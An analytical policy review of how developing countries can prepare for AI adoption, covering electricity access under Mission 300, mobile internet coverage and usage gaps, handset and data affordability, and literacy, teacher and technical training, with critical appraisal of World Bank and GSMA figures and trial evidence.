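In June 2026, the World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026) announced that Mission 300 had connected over 50 million people in 40 countries. Africa Confidential's *Electricity drive confronts financing gap* (2026) still gave the same total in late September. The African Development Bank's share was small when it opened its own public tracker earlier in the year, with 5.2 million people connected through its active projects (Jambo Africa, 2026).

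The two banks estimate how many people gain electricity at home by multiplying the number of new household connections by the country's average household size. Each connection must reach at least Tier 1, with four hours of electricity a day. Solar lanterns and repairs or upgrades to an existing supply do not count. The banks track power for schools, clinics and businesses separately.

Counting first connections is an awkward way to measure progress toward the power supply that AI needs. The headline total rises when a family gets a solar kit too small to charge a smartphone fully, but not when a project gives a village clinic enough power for a laptop and a satellite terminal or ends a town's daily blackouts. The banks have good reasons to count first connections, since a family with no light at all has the most to gain. But a government that wants to spread the use of AI also needs a target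 for reliable power at public buildings and workplaces.

The banks also count connections made since July 2023, nine months before the launch, including those from older projects. According to Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026), the banks say large projects take years to deliver, so new ones alone could not reach the goal by 2030. That is reasonable, and the rule is public, but it means some of the 50 million would have got electricity without Mission 300. Connections are now being made at nearly double the pace recorded at the start, which is better evidence of the program's effect, though other factors could have contributed.

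Mission 300 is behind the steady pace needed to meet its goal. By the end of June 2026, 40 percent of the counting period had passed (36 of 90 months), and the banks had reached 17 percent of the goal. The Rockefeller Foundation expects a sharp rise by 2028, as projects approved in 2025 and 2026 start to deliver. Electricity projects tend to deliver late, so a slow start does not rule out success, but the banks now need to average about 4.6 million people a month for the rest of the period, more than triple their average of about 1.4 million so far.

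Progress is also uneven. Tanzania (7.5 million people), Ethiopia (4.6 million) and private-sector schemes in Nigeria (more than 4.5 million) account for about a third of the total. Africa Confidential argues that the programme favours governments that lenders consider bankable over the places with the greatest need. The access figures partly support this claim. In South Sudan, Chad and Malawi, which have the world's lowest access rates, the number of people without electricity rose between 2023 and 2024. Even if the programme reached all 300 million people, a little under half of those in the region who lack electricity today would still be without it, not counting population growth.

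### How electrification goes wrong

Many families live near a power line but have no electricity. In Burundi, Liberia and Rwanda, ESMAP found that only 31 to 38 percent of households in communities with a grid had connected to it, because of connection fees and the cost of wiring a house. A map of power lines doesn't show this, so a government has to count the connected households within reach of each line and check how much electricity they use. If most use almost none, they may be unable to afford the power or the appliances. Helping with fees and wiring often costs less than building new lines.

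A utility that collects too little from its customers cannot maintain its network or buy enough power, so service gradually gets worse and customers become less willing to pay. The usual measure of this problem is commercial losses, the share of electricity lost to theft, faulty meters or unpaid bills. In Guinea, these losses were 40 percent in 2025, and the World Bank projects that prepaid meters will help reduce them to 20 percent by 2030.

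Prepaid meters also carry a risk, because they depend on a company to keep the payment system running. The Rockefeller Foundation reports that Mission 300's partners had to provide emergency support after learning that the closure of one smart-metering provider could cut off a million people. Contracts for these meters should specify who takes over the system if the supplier fails.

Utilities' two standard measures of outages are how many times a year the average customer loses power and for how many hours in total. Both are averages over the whole network, and utilities often miss faults on the small local lines that serve a village. Cheap loggers plugged into sockets at a sample of schools and clinics would measure outages better. They should record when each cut happens, not just the total hours, because a clinic that loses power for six hours every night is much better off than one that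 loses it for six hours every working day. They should also record the voltage, since low voltage can stop equipment working even when the power is on.

Solar systems fail when their batteries wear out and nobody replaces them. Official statistics are poor at detecting this. ESMAP estimates that 449 million people have Tier 1 or Tier 2 off-grid solar, based on sales and an assumed lifespan, typically three years for a solar home system, without checking whether each system still works. The International Renewable Energy Agency, using a narrower definition, counted 31 million people living off the grid with quality-verified solar home systems. Most of the difference comes from what each body includes, but neither figure shows how many systems can still power a laptop in the evening. Finding out requires visiting a sample of sites two or three years after installation and measuring how long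 the battery lasts under its normal load.

### What electricity does on its own

The strongest evidence on household connections comes from an experiment in western Kenya. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020), Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered grid connections at randomly chosen prices to households in 150 communities. Nearly everyone accepted a free connection, about a quarter paid $171, and almost nobody paid the full price of about $400. The newly connected households used very little electricity. Over the following years, the researchers found no meaningful effect on the households' economic situation, health or children's test scores.

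*Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Fiona Burlig and Louis Preonas, 2024) studied a far larger programme in India and also found little economic gain in small villages. Villages were eligible for electrification only if they had a settlement of at least 300 people. The study compared villages just above and just below this cut-off, which were otherwise alike, so a difference between them was probably due to the programme. Electricity use rose, but the economic gains in villages of about that size were close to zero. The gains appeared to be greater in larger villages.

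Other studies have found substantial benefits. In *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (2011), Taryn Dinkelman compared South African communities that got the grid early with others that did not. Some got it early partly because their land was flatter, which made building there cheaper. Women's employment rose by about 9 percentage points within five years, apparently because electric cooking and lighting reduced their housework. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, since flat land may help a local economy in other ways. Still, electricity plausibly did more where families could afford a stove than in Kenya, where they could afford little beyond the connection.

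Light alone seems to do little for learning. For *Can Solar Lanterns Improve Youth Academic Performance?* (2019), Yuya Kudo, Abu Shonchoy and Kazushi Takahashi gave solar lanterns to randomly chosen pupils in Bangladesh. The pupils studied longer at night, but their exam results did not improve.

Reliability may matter more than the connection itself. In *Does the Quality of Electricity Matter?* (2014), a study of rural India, Ujjayant Chakravorty, Martino Pelli and Beyza Ural Marchand estimated that a grid connection raised households' non-farm income by about 9 percent over eleven years, and that a better supply, with fewer outages and more hours a day, raised it by about 29 percent. In *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (2016), Hunt Allcott, Allan Collard-Wexler and Stephen O'Connell found that shortages cut the average Indian plant's revenue by 5 to 10 percent, with heavier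 losses at plants without generators. Neither study was an experiment, but both give governments reason to improve unreliable supply as well as extend the grid.

All this research concerns electricity that arrived before AI chatbots. An electricity connection might be more useful now that people can get medical or farming advice on a phone, or the Kenyan result might recur because families with power still cannot afford a smartphone or data. A government could test this by adding devices, an internet connection and an AI tool at a random half of the schools it electrifies, and comparing what pupils learn in the two groups.

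## Extending internet access and device ownership

A clinic with electricity still needs an internet connection and a device that can use it. Some people cannot use online AI tools because they have no mobile internet signal. Others have coverage but do not use mobile internet, which the industry calls the usage gap. A third group is online, but their connection is too slow, unreliable or expensive for the tool they want. New masts help only people without a signal, who are now a small minority of those offline.

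### Coverage, use and quality

In the newest worldwide figures, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G signal, but only 76 percent use the internet (ITU 2026). The gaps between rich and poor countries are much wider.

| 2026 | World | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
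|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 76% | 93% | 32% |
| People within reach of 5G | 59% | 86% | 4% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | 84% | over 95% | 57% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | – | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, counted 3.4 billion people who did not use mobile internet at the end of 2025. Of these, 3.1 billion lived within reach of a signal (the usage gap) and about 300 million did not (the coverage gap).

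ITU puts the number of people offline much lower, at 2 billion, because it counts anyone who uses the internet as online. GSMA counts only people who use mobile internet on their own device, so a woman who borrows her brother's phone is offline by its definition. GSMA's stricter count may be the better measure of who can use AI tools, since few people will ask a chatbot about a pregnancy or a debt on someone else's phone.

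Mobile broadband reaches 92 percent of people in Africa, but only 28 percent use it on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. The usage gap is the 64 percent who have coverage but don't use it on their own device. *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that 4G reaches 83 percent of Africans and 5G reaches 15 percent.

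The usage gap can grow even as more people get online. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that the share of Africans without coverage fell from 41 to 9 percent between 2015 and 2024, while the usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points. These figures imply that the share of people using mobile internet rose from about 15 to 27 percent. The gap widened because coverage rose by more percentage points than use did. Governments should therefore track the number of users as well as the gap.

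Connections in poorer countries are also slower. The World Bank reports speeds below 25 megabits per second in low- and lower-middle-income countries, compared with more than 300 in high-income countries. Whether this matters depends on the AI tool. The rough estimates in the table below assume 50 kilobytes for a text question and its answer, 2 megabytes (MB) for a photo, 1 MB for a minute of voice and 7.5 MB for a minute of low-resolution video.

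| Use each day | Data a month | Share of the 3.4 GB average in low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ten text questions to a chatbot | 15 MB | less than 1% |
| Two photos, such as a diseased leaf or a rash | 120 MB | 4% |
| Ten minutes of spoken conversation | 300 MB | 9% |
| Ten minutes of video lessons | 2,250 MB | 66% |

A text chatbot needs so little data that it can work on a slow connection. If a class of 40 pupils shares 25 megabits per second, each pupil has about 0.6, which is enough for text or speech but not for each to watch a separate video. An unreliable connection is a bigger problem than a slow one because a nurse, for example, needs the answer while the patient is in the room.

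Ministries may also be able to get more out of the phones their staff already carry by improving the design of the apps on them. In a trial in Mali, Yang and colleagues (2021) gave some community health workers a version of their phone app with an improved user interface. These workers were more than twice as likely to meet their target for home visits. The trial did not measure patients' health.

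High prices often keep use low. According to ITU, a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2 percent of average income in the median country, below the UN target of 2 percent. In the least developed countries, a UN category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group, the median is 6.1 percent. Fixed broadband is even less affordable. The World Bank reports that a limited subscription, with 5 GB of data, costs 29 percent of average monthly income in low-income countries. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) reports that mobile networks provided 84 percent of broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, and the high price of fixed broadband helps explain that share.

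### Why a phone is not the same as a smartphone

In 2024, 63 percent of adults in low-income countries owned a mobile phone, compared with 95 percent in upper-middle- and high-income countries. The World Bank takes these figures from the Global Findex survey by Leora Klapper and colleagues (2025). ITU's figure for low-income countries is lower, at 57 percent, partly because it includes children from the age of ten.

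The World Bank's charts of the same survey show that many more adults in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. In Africa, 24 percent of the population owned a smartphone in 2024, compared with 56 percent worldwide, according to TelecomLead.

The type of phone a person has determines which AI tools they can use. With a smartphone and a data plan, a farmer can photograph a diseased leaf, use a chatbot inside a messaging app or hear an answer read aloud. A smartphone without data can still run some AI models offline. Someone with a basic phone can only use services that work by call or text. In a country where a quarter of people have smartphones, a ministry that builds an app for farmers excludes most of them.

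Country averages can mislead here too, because smartphone owners are probably younger, richer and more urban than the people who most need health or farming services. Devex reports a GSMA estimate that rural adults in low- and middle-income countries are 25 percent less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet.

### What a smartphone and data cost

Published estimates of the cost of a smartphone range from 16 to 76 percent of a month's income, mainly because they cover different groups of people.

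| Whose income | Cost as a share of a month's income |
|---|---|
| Average person, low- and middle-income countries, 2024 | 16% |
| Average person, Africa | 26% |
| Average person, low-income countries, 2024 | about 60% |
| Poorest 40 percent, Africa | up to 67% |
| Poorest fifth, low- and middle-income countries, end of 2025 | 44% |
| Poorest fifth, Sub-Saharan Africa, end of 2025 | 76% |

The first row comes from TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*, and the two African rows come from African Business' *Cheaper smartphones can close Africa's digital divide, says GSMA* (2026). The World Bank's figure for low-income countries uses the price of a typical smartphone, while GSMA's figures for the poorest fifth use the price of the cheapest handsets that can go online.

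As a worked example, Rwanda is a low-income country with a national income of roughly $1,000 per person a year, or $83 a month. The example uses a handset price of $54, the 2024 median for an entry-level model across low- and middle-income countries, and the median data price for the least developed countries. Actual prices in Kigali will differ.

| | Price | Share of the average monthly income | Share for someone on half the average |
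|---|---|---|---|
| Handset, paid once | $54 | 65% | 130% |
| Data plan, each month | $5.08 | 6% | 12% |
| Data plan at the UN target | $1.67 | 2% | 4% |

The $54 handset is the larger obstacle on the day of purchase, but data costs more over time, at $61 a year. If the handset price includes 16 percent value added tax, abolishing the tax would save the buyer about $7 once, while bringing data down to the UN target would save $41 every year. If a government lowers only phone prices, people may buy phones and then be unable to afford data.

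Phones are also getting more expensive, partly because the AI boom has data centres competing with phone makers for memory chips. According to GSMA, the price of memory more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026, then rose another 80 to 90 percent in the spring, which makes it at least 3.6 times what it was less than a year earlier. GSMA had estimated that almost 1.6 billion people who have coverage but don't use it could afford a $30 smartphone. It now considers that price unattainable, and forecasters expect sales of phones under $100 to collapse. Most figures in the cost table predate the worst of this increase.

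In surveys by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, the cost of handsets is the biggest barrier to using mobile internet, ahead of a lack of digital skills. GSMA's members sell data and pay for masts, so they benefit when governments focus on the price and taxation of phones. The ranking is still plausible, because most people who have mobile internet coverage but don't use it lack an internet-enabled device. But governments should also press operators to lower the price of data.

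### Extending the signal

To expand broadband, the World Bank recommends that governments first attract private investment by admitting foreign companies, enforcing fair competition and applying rules consistently. For example, it credits India's gradual opening of its telecoms sector, which eventually allowed 100 percent foreign ownership, with spurring competition and rapid growth in internet use.

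Competition clearly helped lower data prices in India, but the role of foreign ownership is less certain. Prices fell most steeply after the Indian conglomerate Reliance launched its Jio network in 2016. Jio offered free data for months and forced its rivals to cut their prices. The World Bank cites a web page from India's investment promotion agency and a UN trade report, and neither separates the effect of foreign investment from that of a rich domestic newcomer. The safer lesson is to let in strong new competitors, whatever their nationality. A small, poor country may not attract a company like Jio, because it has far fewer customers to share the cost of a network.

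Competition does little to extend coverage to villages where too few people would pay for service to cover the cost of a mast. A government can make rural coverage a condition of an operator's licence, or award a subsidy to the operator that asks for the smallest one. The World Bank also suggests that companies share fibre-optic networks to avoid building duplicate lines.

Daniel Björkegren's *The Adoption of Network Goods* (2019) provides some evidence for coverage requirements. Björkegren used four and a half years of records from nearly all of Rwanda's mobile subscribers to model why people bought phones, and then simulated different policies. In the simulations, requiring the operator to serve rural areas reduced its profits but left the country better off overall. The records are from the 2000s, when people mainly used phones to call each other, and the gain depended on the people they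 wanted to call also having phones. A new mast today may bring less benefit if nobody nearby owns a smartphone.

Satellites can provide internet access where masts and cables are too expensive. The World Bank reports that Bangladesh, Brazil, Nigeria and Rwanda have opened their markets to providers such as Starlink, OneWeb and SpaceSail and avoided long licensing procedures. Its only source is a June 2024 *New York Times* article about remote tribes in the Amazon, which cannot support the claim about Bangladesh because Bangladesh licensed Starlink in 2025. The World Bank also gives no figures for how many people gained a connection in any of the four countries or what they pay.

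When Starlink launched its satellite internet service in Bangladesh, it charged about $385 for the equipment and at least $35 a month, or about $46 a month in total if the equipment lasts three years. Few rural households could pay that, but a school with 50 regular users would pay less than a dollar per user each month, before the cost of power. Users in the same area share the satellites' capacity, so the service suits scattered sites better than crowded towns. An operator can also use a satellite link to connect a remote mast, which lets villagers go online with ordinary phones.

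### Making devices cheaper

The World Bank supports lower taxes on devices and cites Kenya as its evidence. Kenya removed its 16 percent VAT on mobile handsets in 2009, which the World Bank writes "led to" an increase in purchases of more than 200 percent. The figure comes from a 2011 study that the consultancy Deloitte produced with GSMA, whose members gain when more people own phones.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Removing a 16 percent VAT lowers the price by only about 14 percent (16 ÷ 116), even if shops pass on the whole saving, yet purchases more than tripled. The mobile payment service M-Pesa, launched in 2007, had also given Kenyans a new reason to own a phone, and operators were competing hard on price. The study did not compare Kenya with similar places that kept the tax, so it cannot show how much of the increase would have happened anyway. The World Bank also reports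 a "50–70 percent increase in penetration rates". This looks like a misreading, because phone penetration in the study rose from 50 to 70 percent, or 20 percentage points.

Björkegren's study is better evidence that handset taxes do harm. Each person who buys a phone makes other people's phones more useful, so a tax that deters one buyer also hurts that person's friends and relatives. Including these effects, Björkegren estimated that handset taxes in Rwanda cost society up to 3.1 times the revenue they raised. Taxing phone use instead of handsets would have made poorer users considerably better off. The multiple may be lower for AI tools, because a chatbot is just as useful to a farmer whose neighbours have no phones. The estimate also comes from a model, not from an observed tax change.

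The mobile industry's figures need checking. GSMA has called on African governments to end taxes and duties on phones that cost less than $100, and estimates that this could cut prices by up to 50 percent. A 50 percent cut would require taxes as high as the phone's pre-tax price. Abolishing a 25 percent import duty and an 18 percent VAT charged on top of it, for example, would cut the price by about 32 percent. The same statement refers to three billion people in Africa without meaningful connectivity, which is about twice the continent's population.

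Governments still have good reason to exempt cheap phones from tax, provided they check whether shop prices fall. South Africa, for example, ended a luxury tax on entry-level smartphones but kept it on expensive ones. This loses less revenue than exempting all phones, and more of the benefit goes to people who do not yet have a smartphone.

Loans deal more directly with the problem of having to pay $54 at once. Under pay-as-you-go financing, a customer takes the phone home after a small deposit and pays the rest in instalments, and the lender can lock it remotely if the payments stop. The World Bank cites research by Paul Gertler and colleagues (2025), who used a lender's pricing experiment and a model of its customers to estimate that access to such financing is worth as much to the average user as a 3.4 to 6 percent rise in annual income. But instalments don't make a phone cheaper, and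 people with very irregular incomes risk losing access when money is short.

Giving phones away has had mixed results. In a Tanzanian experiment that the World Bank cites, Philip Roessler and colleagues (2021) gave women smartphones. The women's households consumed more, but most of the women sold or lost their phones within a year. The World Bank concludes that such programmes need to help people use the phones and give them reasons to keep them.

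### Connecting schools and clinics first

The World Bank's priorities for countries at the adoption stage include connecting schools and public hubs early. Many people can share one connection there, and a teacher or nurse can use an AI tool for people who have no phone. A school that signs a long contract also gives a network operator a dependable customer, which may make it worthwhile to extend a line to its village.

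Most rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa still lack consistent internet access, and a school may count as connected even if only one computer, in the head teacher's office, is online. Contracts should therefore tie payment to a working service, with a minimum speed and a limit on outages, and the education ministry should measure how many staff and pupils use it. Schools and clinics also close in the evening, so their shared connections are a poor substitute for a phone, for example when a child falls ill at night.

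### Women's access

Worldwide, 79 percent of men and 74 percent of women use the internet, according to ITU. In low- and middle-income countries, 74 percent of men and 65 percent of women use mobile internet, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, so women are 12 percent less likely to use it than men. That gap has narrowed slightly from 14 percent in GSMA's previous figures. The number of people not using mobile internet includes 810 million women and 595 million men, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). More than two-thirds of these women live in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

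Women in these countries are also 13 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to the World Bank. The gap in internet use is nearly the same size, so smartphone ownership probably explains much of it. The World Bank also cites a review of 76 studies from more than 100 countries, which found that men's adoption of generative AI was about 16 percent higher than women's in 2025. Equal access to devices might not close the gap in AI adoption, because the studies also cover countries where nearly everyone is online.

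A programme that distributes one phone per household may leave women dependent on a husband or son for access. Governments should record who owns and controls each device, and surveys should ask women themselves instead of the head of the household.

### When a connected area stays offline

Mobile operators can see how people use each mast and can share totals with a government without identifying customers. School and clinic routers keep similar records. The patterns below may indicate what to check first, but they do not prove what is wrong.

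| Sign | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|
| Few phones connecting to a 4G mast can use 4G | People lack suitable phones |
| Many people have smartphones but rarely buy data | Data is too expensive, or people see little use for it |
| Data use jumps after people buy a bundle, then stops for weeks | People run out of data they can afford |
| Use drops at the same hours every day | Power cuts or an overloaded network |
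| A school's router serves only two or three devices | The connection does not reach classrooms, or staff have not shared it |
| Men use data far more than women | Women lack their own phones, money or permission to use them |

BusinessDay reports GSMA's estimate that about 2 billion of the 3.1 billion people in the usage gap have no internet-enabled device. The other 1.1 billion or so already have one, so cheaper handsets would not bring them online. Some need cheaper data, and others cannot read well enough to use the internet, do not know how to use it, or have found nothing online in their own language.

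## Teaching basic, digital and technical skills

A person with a phone and a signal still has to ask an AI tool a question, understand the answer and decide whether to act on it. Someone else has to build the tool or adapt it to the local language. These skills fall roughly into three levels.

| Level | Examples | Step it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reading, arithmetic, reasoning | All three, starting with adopting |
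| Digital | Using a phone or computer, asking a chatbot useful questions, checking its answers | All three, starting with adopting |
| Technical | Preparing data, adjusting a model, running it on a server | Adapting and, at research level, advancing |

The World Bank groups the first two levels together as "foundational" and lists no technical skills for countries that are only adopting AI. It is fair to leave out AI engineers, but a school that only uses a chatbot still needs someone who can fix its router.

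### How many children can read

The Bank's figure for Sub-Saharan Africa, that 89 percent of 10-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, comes from *The State of Global Learning Poverty* (2022), by the World Bank, UNESCO, UNICEF and others. For each country, the statisticians take the share of primary-age children who are out of school and assume that none of them can read. They then add the pupils who score below a minimum level on a reading test near the end of primary school:

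share who cannot read = out of school + (in school × share of pupils below the minimum)

If 20 percent of children were out of school and 86 percent of pupils fell below the minimum, the combined share would be 20 + (80 × 0.86), or about 89 percent.

The 89 percent figure is partly a projection. The estimate for 2019 was 86 percent, and the organisations raised it to account for the learning they expected children to lose while the pandemic closed schools. The children it describes are now about 14, and most of today's 10-year-olds started school after the closures. The 2026 report also gives a "worldwide" figure of 70 percent, which in the original covers only low- and middle-income countries.

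Pupils usually take these tests in the language of the classroom, often English or French, which many of them do not speak at home. A child who fails a test in French may still understand a spoken explanation in Wolof. The figure also leaves out adults, who are the most likely to use AI tools for farming or business. UNESCO puts adult literacy in the region at about two-thirds, though much of that estimate is based on people reporting their own literacy. A written chatbot would therefore exclude a large minority of adults too. This is a good reason to build tools that people can talk to in their own language.

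### Why a spoken answer still takes skill to use

People can use a voice tool without being able to read, but they still have to tell good advice from bad. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a trial with people who could read. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. They gave a randomly chosen half free use of a business adviser on WhatsApp, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half received written business guides, which hardly anyone used. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about revenue and profits.

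The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much results vary between businesses. "Weaker" and "stronger" businesses are those below and above the median before the trial.

| Businesses | Effect of the adviser | 95 percent confidence interval | Rough equivalent in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.07 | No detectable change |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |
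| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |

The interval for the stronger half includes zero, so the harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. The World Bank presents both findings as equally certain. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, is more careful, putting the loss for weaker businesses at nearly 10 percent and saying that stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%".

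Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per owner, but they used it differently. Weaker owners who had the adviser were 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising, which can easily cost more than they bring in. Stronger owners more often picked something specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or gaming accessories to rent out in a cybercafé. This explanation is less certain than the difference between weaker and stronger businesses, because Otis and colleagues planned that comparison in advance but worked out the explanation after seeing the results.

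The trial supports giving owners practice in weighing advice against their own circumstances. Hearing the same two dozen suggestions read aloud would not have helped an owner choose among them. The trial does not show that more schooling would have helped, because the median owner was 26 and had a college degree, and the researchers divided owners by business results, not education. The trial used a 2023 model, and today's are far more capable, but even a very good model lacks any facts about the business that the owner leaves out.

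A later trial, the start-up experiment described earlier, gave entrepreneurs more guidance and had better results. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning 2026) reports that founders who saw other firms' examples found 44 percent more uses for AI. According to the World Bank, they also completed 12 percent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The revenue figure needs some caution because a few very successful start-ups can raise an average.

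### Raising basic skills at low cost

Two ways of teaching reading have unusually good evidence. With structured lessons, teachers receive a detailed plan for each day, pupils get matching books, and coaches visit to help. With teaching at the child's level, a school groups children by reading level instead of age for part of the day, so a 10-year-old who does not know the letters starts with letters.

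*The Impact of Education Programmes on Learning and School Participation* (Birte Snilstveit and colleagues, 2015) pools studies of structured lessons. *Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of teaching at the child's level in Indian government schools. The figures in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

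| Programme | Effect on language scores, in standard deviations | A child in the middle of the class moves from the 50th percentile to the |
|---|---|---|
| Structured lessons, average across studies | 0.23 | 59th |
| Teaching at the child's level by government teachers, Haryana | 0.15 | 56th |
| Teaching at the child's level in intensive camps, Uttar Pradesh | 0.70 | 76th |

In the Indian study, the training failed in Bihar and Uttarakhand, where government teachers attended it and liked it but mostly went on teaching as before. The method worked in Haryana after the state set aside a fixed hour for it and sent supervisors to support teachers. In Uttar Pradesh, staff of the charity Pratham ran the camps themselves for 40 days in school time, plus short summer sessions, with support from village volunteers they had trained. The camps had a larger effect than the Haryana version, but they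 relied least on ordinary teachers and may be the hardest to run in every school.

Kenyan evidence also suggests that training alone is not enough. *Identifying the Essential Ingredients to Literacy and Numeracy Improvement* (2018), by Benjamin Piper and colleagues, compared schools that received teacher training and coaching with schools that also received pupils' books, and with schools that received all of this plus lesson guides. Pupils in the last group learned the most, and their programme also produced the most learning for the money.

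Costs vary with salaries and the distance coaches have to travel. Noam Angrist and colleagues (2020), in *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently?*, estimated that the most cost-effective programmes deliver the equivalent of three extra years of high-quality schooling for $100 per child. Converting test scores into years of schooling takes several assumptions, and the average programme achieves less, but few other investments in this field look as cost-effective.

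Better reading lessons, however, will take years to affect the use of AI. A child who learns to read at eight in 2027 will start work in the late 2030s, when most of the decade that the World Bank has in mind will be over. Governments have ample reason to teach children to read regardless of AI. To increase adoption in the next few years, they need to teach adults, and teachers are an obvious group to start with.

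### Preparing teachers

The World Bank's figures on teachers come from a 2024 survey by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

| Share of teachers | High-income | Upper-middle-income | Lower-middle-income | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in teaching in the past year | 39% | 45% | 51% | 41% |
| Say they need training in using AI | 64% | 65% | 77% | 65% |
| Had training that covered AI in the past year | 40% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

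The Bank's text describes the second row as a "high need", but according to the note to its table, the row also includes teachers who reported a moderate need. The lower-middle-income column covers only five countries. The survey included no low-income countries, so it does not show what share of teachers use AI in a country such as Malawi.

Sierra Leone is a better example of a very poor school system. A typical primary teacher there has 42 pupils, and the median teacher in one survey had attended two training courses in three years. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (Choi et al., 2023) describes TheTeacher.AI, a free assistant that answers teachers' questions over WhatsApp. The developers chose WhatsApp because teachers already knew it and it uses little data. They aimed the tool at teachers because few pupils have devices and because they worried about children's safety. In a 2024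 version of the study, which covered 193 teachers in 122 schools, teachers asked mainly about lesson plans, managing a class and the subjects they taught.

In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren and colleagues (2025) compared the assistant with web search. In an average 30-day period, 53 percent of the teachers used the assistant at least once, while only 25 percent said they used web search for teaching at least monthly. That is a good result for a new tool, but nearly half the teachers did not use it in such a period, although 91 percent used WhatsApp every day.

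This comparison does not test the World Bank's point that guidance raises use, because it compares two sources of information, not trained and untrained teachers. Even comparing trained and untrained teachers could mislead, since the keenest teachers may be the most likely to attend training. Cannanure (2026), in *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs*, studied chatbot-based training in Cameroon, but with only 14 teachers, too few to settle the question. An education ministry could test it cheaply by giving every teacher in a district the assistant and giving a random half of them a coach for a term.

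### AI courses and digital training

The World Bank sensibly defines AI literacy as understanding that an AI system can produce an answer that looks right but is wrong, getting used to checking, and using the tools ethically. Pupils do not need to code. For countries with little money, the Bank suggests teaching AI literacy within existing subjects, for instance by discussing AI-made misinformation in social studies.

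Rwanda is trying out AI modules in secondary schools, and its education ministry announced in February 2026 that the first round of a national training day had reached 5,000 teachers. The Bank also mentions courses in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It gives no results from any of these programs, so governments can borrow the materials but can't yet be confident that they work.

Older research suggests that people learn to use a device fairly easily once they have one, but that this does little to improve their other skills. In *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (2019), Ofer Malamud and colleagues gave laptops and home internet access to randomly chosen children in Lima. The children became better at using computers and the internet, but no better at reading or maths. Adults may get more out of courses tied to a particular kind of job. In *Can Job Training Decrease Women's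 Self-Defeating Biases?* (2017), Kevin Croke, Markus Goldstein and Alaka Holla studied computer-based office training for Nigerian graduates. Two years later, those offered the course were about a quarter more likely to work in the industry it prepared them for, but no more likely to have a job at all.

### Training firms

The World Bank credits AI Klub, a Czech programme, with raising AI adoption by 26 percent. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez 2025) describes a trial of the programme with 168 small and medium-sized firms. The researchers randomly selected 112 firms and invited them to workshops between October 2024 and February 2025, where owners practised using ChatGPT and the design tool Canva for marketing, sales and finance. The other 56 firms received nothing during the trial.

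The comparison group had only 56 firms, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller than 26 percent. It is also unclear whether the Bank means percent or percentage points. If half of the comparison firms used AI, adoption among invited firms would be 63 percent under the first reading and 76 percent under the second. The researchers registered the trial in April 2025, after the workshops had ended, so registration offers less protection against selective reporting of favorable results. The Bank adds that sales and profits grew more at participating firms than at similar firms that "did not complete the program". This comparison is weaker than one between all invited firms and those not invited, because owners who finish a course may well already be better managers.

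In another trial, with over 200 firms each in Poland, Bulgaria and Slovakia, small vouchers for digital technology had modest effects, and adding advice on technology and management doubled them, according to slides published by the World Bank. This fits the start-up experiment and the survey in which firms named lack of knowledge as an obstacle. But all four countries are far richer than Kenya or Nigeria, where many owners could not leave the shop for a day of training.

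### Technical training and skilled emigrants

Adapting AI to local needs takes data engineers, people who can adjust and run models, and specialists who also understand farming or medicine. Colleges in developing countries are poorly equipped to train them. The World Bank reports that their courses are often five to ten years out of date and that only 31 percent of African universities offer a dedicated AI programme.

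Vocational training typically puts only two or three more people in every hundred into work, according to David McKenzie's 2017 review, *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* Some programmes do much better. For *Tackling Youth Unemployment* (2020), Livia Alfonsi and colleagues randomly offered young Ugandans six months of training either at a vocational college or inside a firm. Those trained in firms found work sooner, but the college group overtook them, probably because its members had a certificate to show the next employer. The World Bank argues that many AI skills are best learned on the job. The Ugandan result suggests that workers trained that way should also receive a qualification that other employers recognise.

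Governments also have to choose what to train people for. The Bank cites American research finding that workers who retrained in broadly useful skills earned significantly more than those who trained for AI-intensive occupations. It also reports that 16 percent of occupations dominated by women are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 3 percent of those dominated by men, largely because so many women do clerical work. A traditional secretarial course may therefore prepare young women for jobs that will soon be scarce.

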